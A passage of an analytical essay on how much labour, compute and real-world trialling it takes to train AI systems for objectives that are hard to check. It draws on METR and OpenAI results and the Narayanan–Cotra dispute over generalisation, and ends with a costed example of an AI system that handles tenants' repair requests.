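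It may be unclear whether a lawyer's advice was right until a court rules, and experts may disagree even then. If each round of feedback takes six months, ten rounds take five years. Teams can train on experts' ratings instead, but then the system learns to give advice that experts rate highly, and those ratings may be poor predictors of the eventual result.

Little has been published on how much work and compute it takes to train AI systems for such tasks, so the best available evidence is on how well general models already do them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. The models did worse where the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*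 (2026) reports that AI models designed new tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Automatic checking doesn't guarantee success either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for agents doing the company's own research work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Code is usually easier to test than research, so the difficulty of checking can't explain this ranking. A forecaster therefore needs results for the particular kind of work being forecast.

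AI models have improved quickly on a realistic legal test, but they still fail most of its tasks. Benjamin Todd reports in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and that by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.

### The dispute over generalisation

Narayanan argued in 2025 that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An agent that books travel has to encounter real problems to learn from them. Collecting that experience takes time, and few customers want to put up with its failures. Much of the learning would therefore have to happen inside real organisations. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also from 2025 and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

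Narayanan told Cotra that substantial generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would count against his view. He thought the most persuasive experiment would be to develop, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world ability such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

Cotra thought AI companies were attempting this and might succeed. In her example, 10 million practice runs on video games might reduce the number of real-world examples needed to train a lawyer or an engineer from 10 million to 10,000. If an expert charged $25 to grade each example, the bill would fall from $250 million to $250,000. Her numbers were hypothetical, but they show how much training costs could depend on which side of the dispute is right.

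#### Progress since 2025

Results since then support Cotra most clearly on tasks with automatic checks. The model that practised on its own bugs got better at problems described by people, although it had never trained on such descriptions. The language model that played Snake improved at maths. But both improvements were on tasks with checkable answers, unlike planning a wedding. The walking robot learned a real-world ability in simulation, but researchers had managed this with four-legged robots well before 2025, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about the dispute.

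Progress on software has also beaten expectations, including Cotra's. In January 2026, the best model succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person about five hours, and she predicted that this would rise to about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that by early March, a model released two and a half months after the previous leader had reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

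The broadest evidence that AI can speed up training work comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

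METR's finding mostly concerns work with clear answers, so it doesn't settle what happens in other work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have been especially useful here because Narayanan's argument is about a bottleneck.

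#### Why faster engineers don't make everything faster

Even where AI helps a great deal, a tenfold increase in engineers' speed doesn't make a project ten times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to find how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. A simplified version of her model is

research progress = √(labour × computing for experiments).

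If computing stays the same, doubling research progress takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Models also improve because companies use more computing for training, so Cotra estimates that methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, which takes 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

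The square root assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and nobody knows whether they do. But the same reasoning applies to a team training a system on one new objective. If the team's experiments have to wait for a robot, a laboratory or a customer, making its engineers faster will mostly increase the time they spend waiting.

Better software can shorten a training run, but it can't make a court rule sooner on a lawsuit. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) examines how much training time would slow progress if AI did all AI research. In its central estimate, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. A sixth doubling, used only to shorten training, would halve the length of each run, so the acceleration would take only about 20% longer.

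#### The gap between tests and daily work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers some of the best recent evidence for the sceptical side. Naam compares the length of task that test scores predict models can complete with the length they complete in daily work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length is 33 times the observed length at OpenAI and 41 times the observed length at Google. Naam puts the observed length at OpenAI at about 12 minutes of human work.

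Naam estimated the predicted lengths from a general measure of ability instead of testing each model directly, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Staff may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower the success rate. But these problems probably don't explain all of such a large gap, and the gap affects costs. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time at a three-hour task can save a lot of labour if a person can check the result in five minutes, but little if checking takes two hours.

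Benjamin Todd replies that being worse at a kind of work is different from improving slowly at it. If the trend continues, he expects models to match human experts at rating arguments in philosophy and AI safety, as measured by one test, in the first half of 2028. He argues that how easily a task can be checked is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. He concedes that progress may be slower than average in creative writing, conceptual reasoning, and choosing which research to do.

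OpenAI's own account fits both views. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk from July, Narayanan still defends his framework but makes an exception for a break in the trend, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

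On present evidence, those who expect training on a new objective to take little work and compute are right about objectives that a program can score, and they may soon be right about others. Narayanan's argument holds up better for the effort needed to find out whether a system does its job in the real world. General models can reduce the number of real examples needed for training, but a team still has to test the finished system on real cases before relying on it.

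### What one objective outside games might cost

Suppose a housing company wants an AI system to handle tenants' repair requests. The system has to ask the right questions, decide how urgent each fault is, and book the right tradesperson. It succeeds if the first visit fixes the problem and no dangerous fault, such as a gas leak, has to wait. The company has records of old requests but no program that can score a new conversation.

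The team starts with a pretrained language model, builds a copy of the booking system, and trains the model there with reinforcement learning while another language model plays the tenants. Experienced staff grade past requests to define what counts as a good decision. Finally, the trained model handles real requests, and a member of staff checks every decision before it takes effect.

The hours, wages and numbers of requests below are invented. The range of computing costs is based on the retraining costs given earlier, about $12,000 for a small model and $63,000 for a large one.

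| Item | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the reward | $15,000 | $120,000 | Staff grade 1,000 requests once, or 4,000 twice, at 15 minutes each and $60 an hour |
| Simulator | $16,000 | $64,000 | 4 to 16 weeks of an engineer's time at $4,000 a week |
| Adapting and debugging the learning program | $8,000 | $32,000 | 2 to 8 weeks at the same rate |
| Computing | $10,000 | $100,000 | Includes experiments as well as the final run |
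| Trial on real requests | $30,000 | $300,000 | Staff check 3,000 or 30,000 decisions, at 10 minutes each and $60 an hour |
| Total | $79,000 | $616,000 | |

The trial is the largest item at both ends of the range, and its length depends on how rare dangerous mistakes must be. If a system makes no such mistake in n independent requests, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 requests without a dangerous mistake, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes 30,000. If the company receives 200 requests a day, the trial lasts 15 days in the first case and 150 in the second, however many chips the company has.

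Coding agents would help with the simulator and the learning program. If they did all of that work and added nothing to the total themselves, the total would fall by 30% at the low end and 16% at the high end. Grading and the trial together make up 57% to 68% of the total, and in a game both would add almost nothing.

An AI judge could take over some of the checking, but the team would first have to compare its verdicts with those of experienced staff, especially on rare and dangerous faults. The estimate also assumes the trial succeeds the first time. If staff find a dangerous mistake and the team retrains the system to fix it, the count has to start again, because retraining can bring back old faults, as it did with the football goalkeeper.
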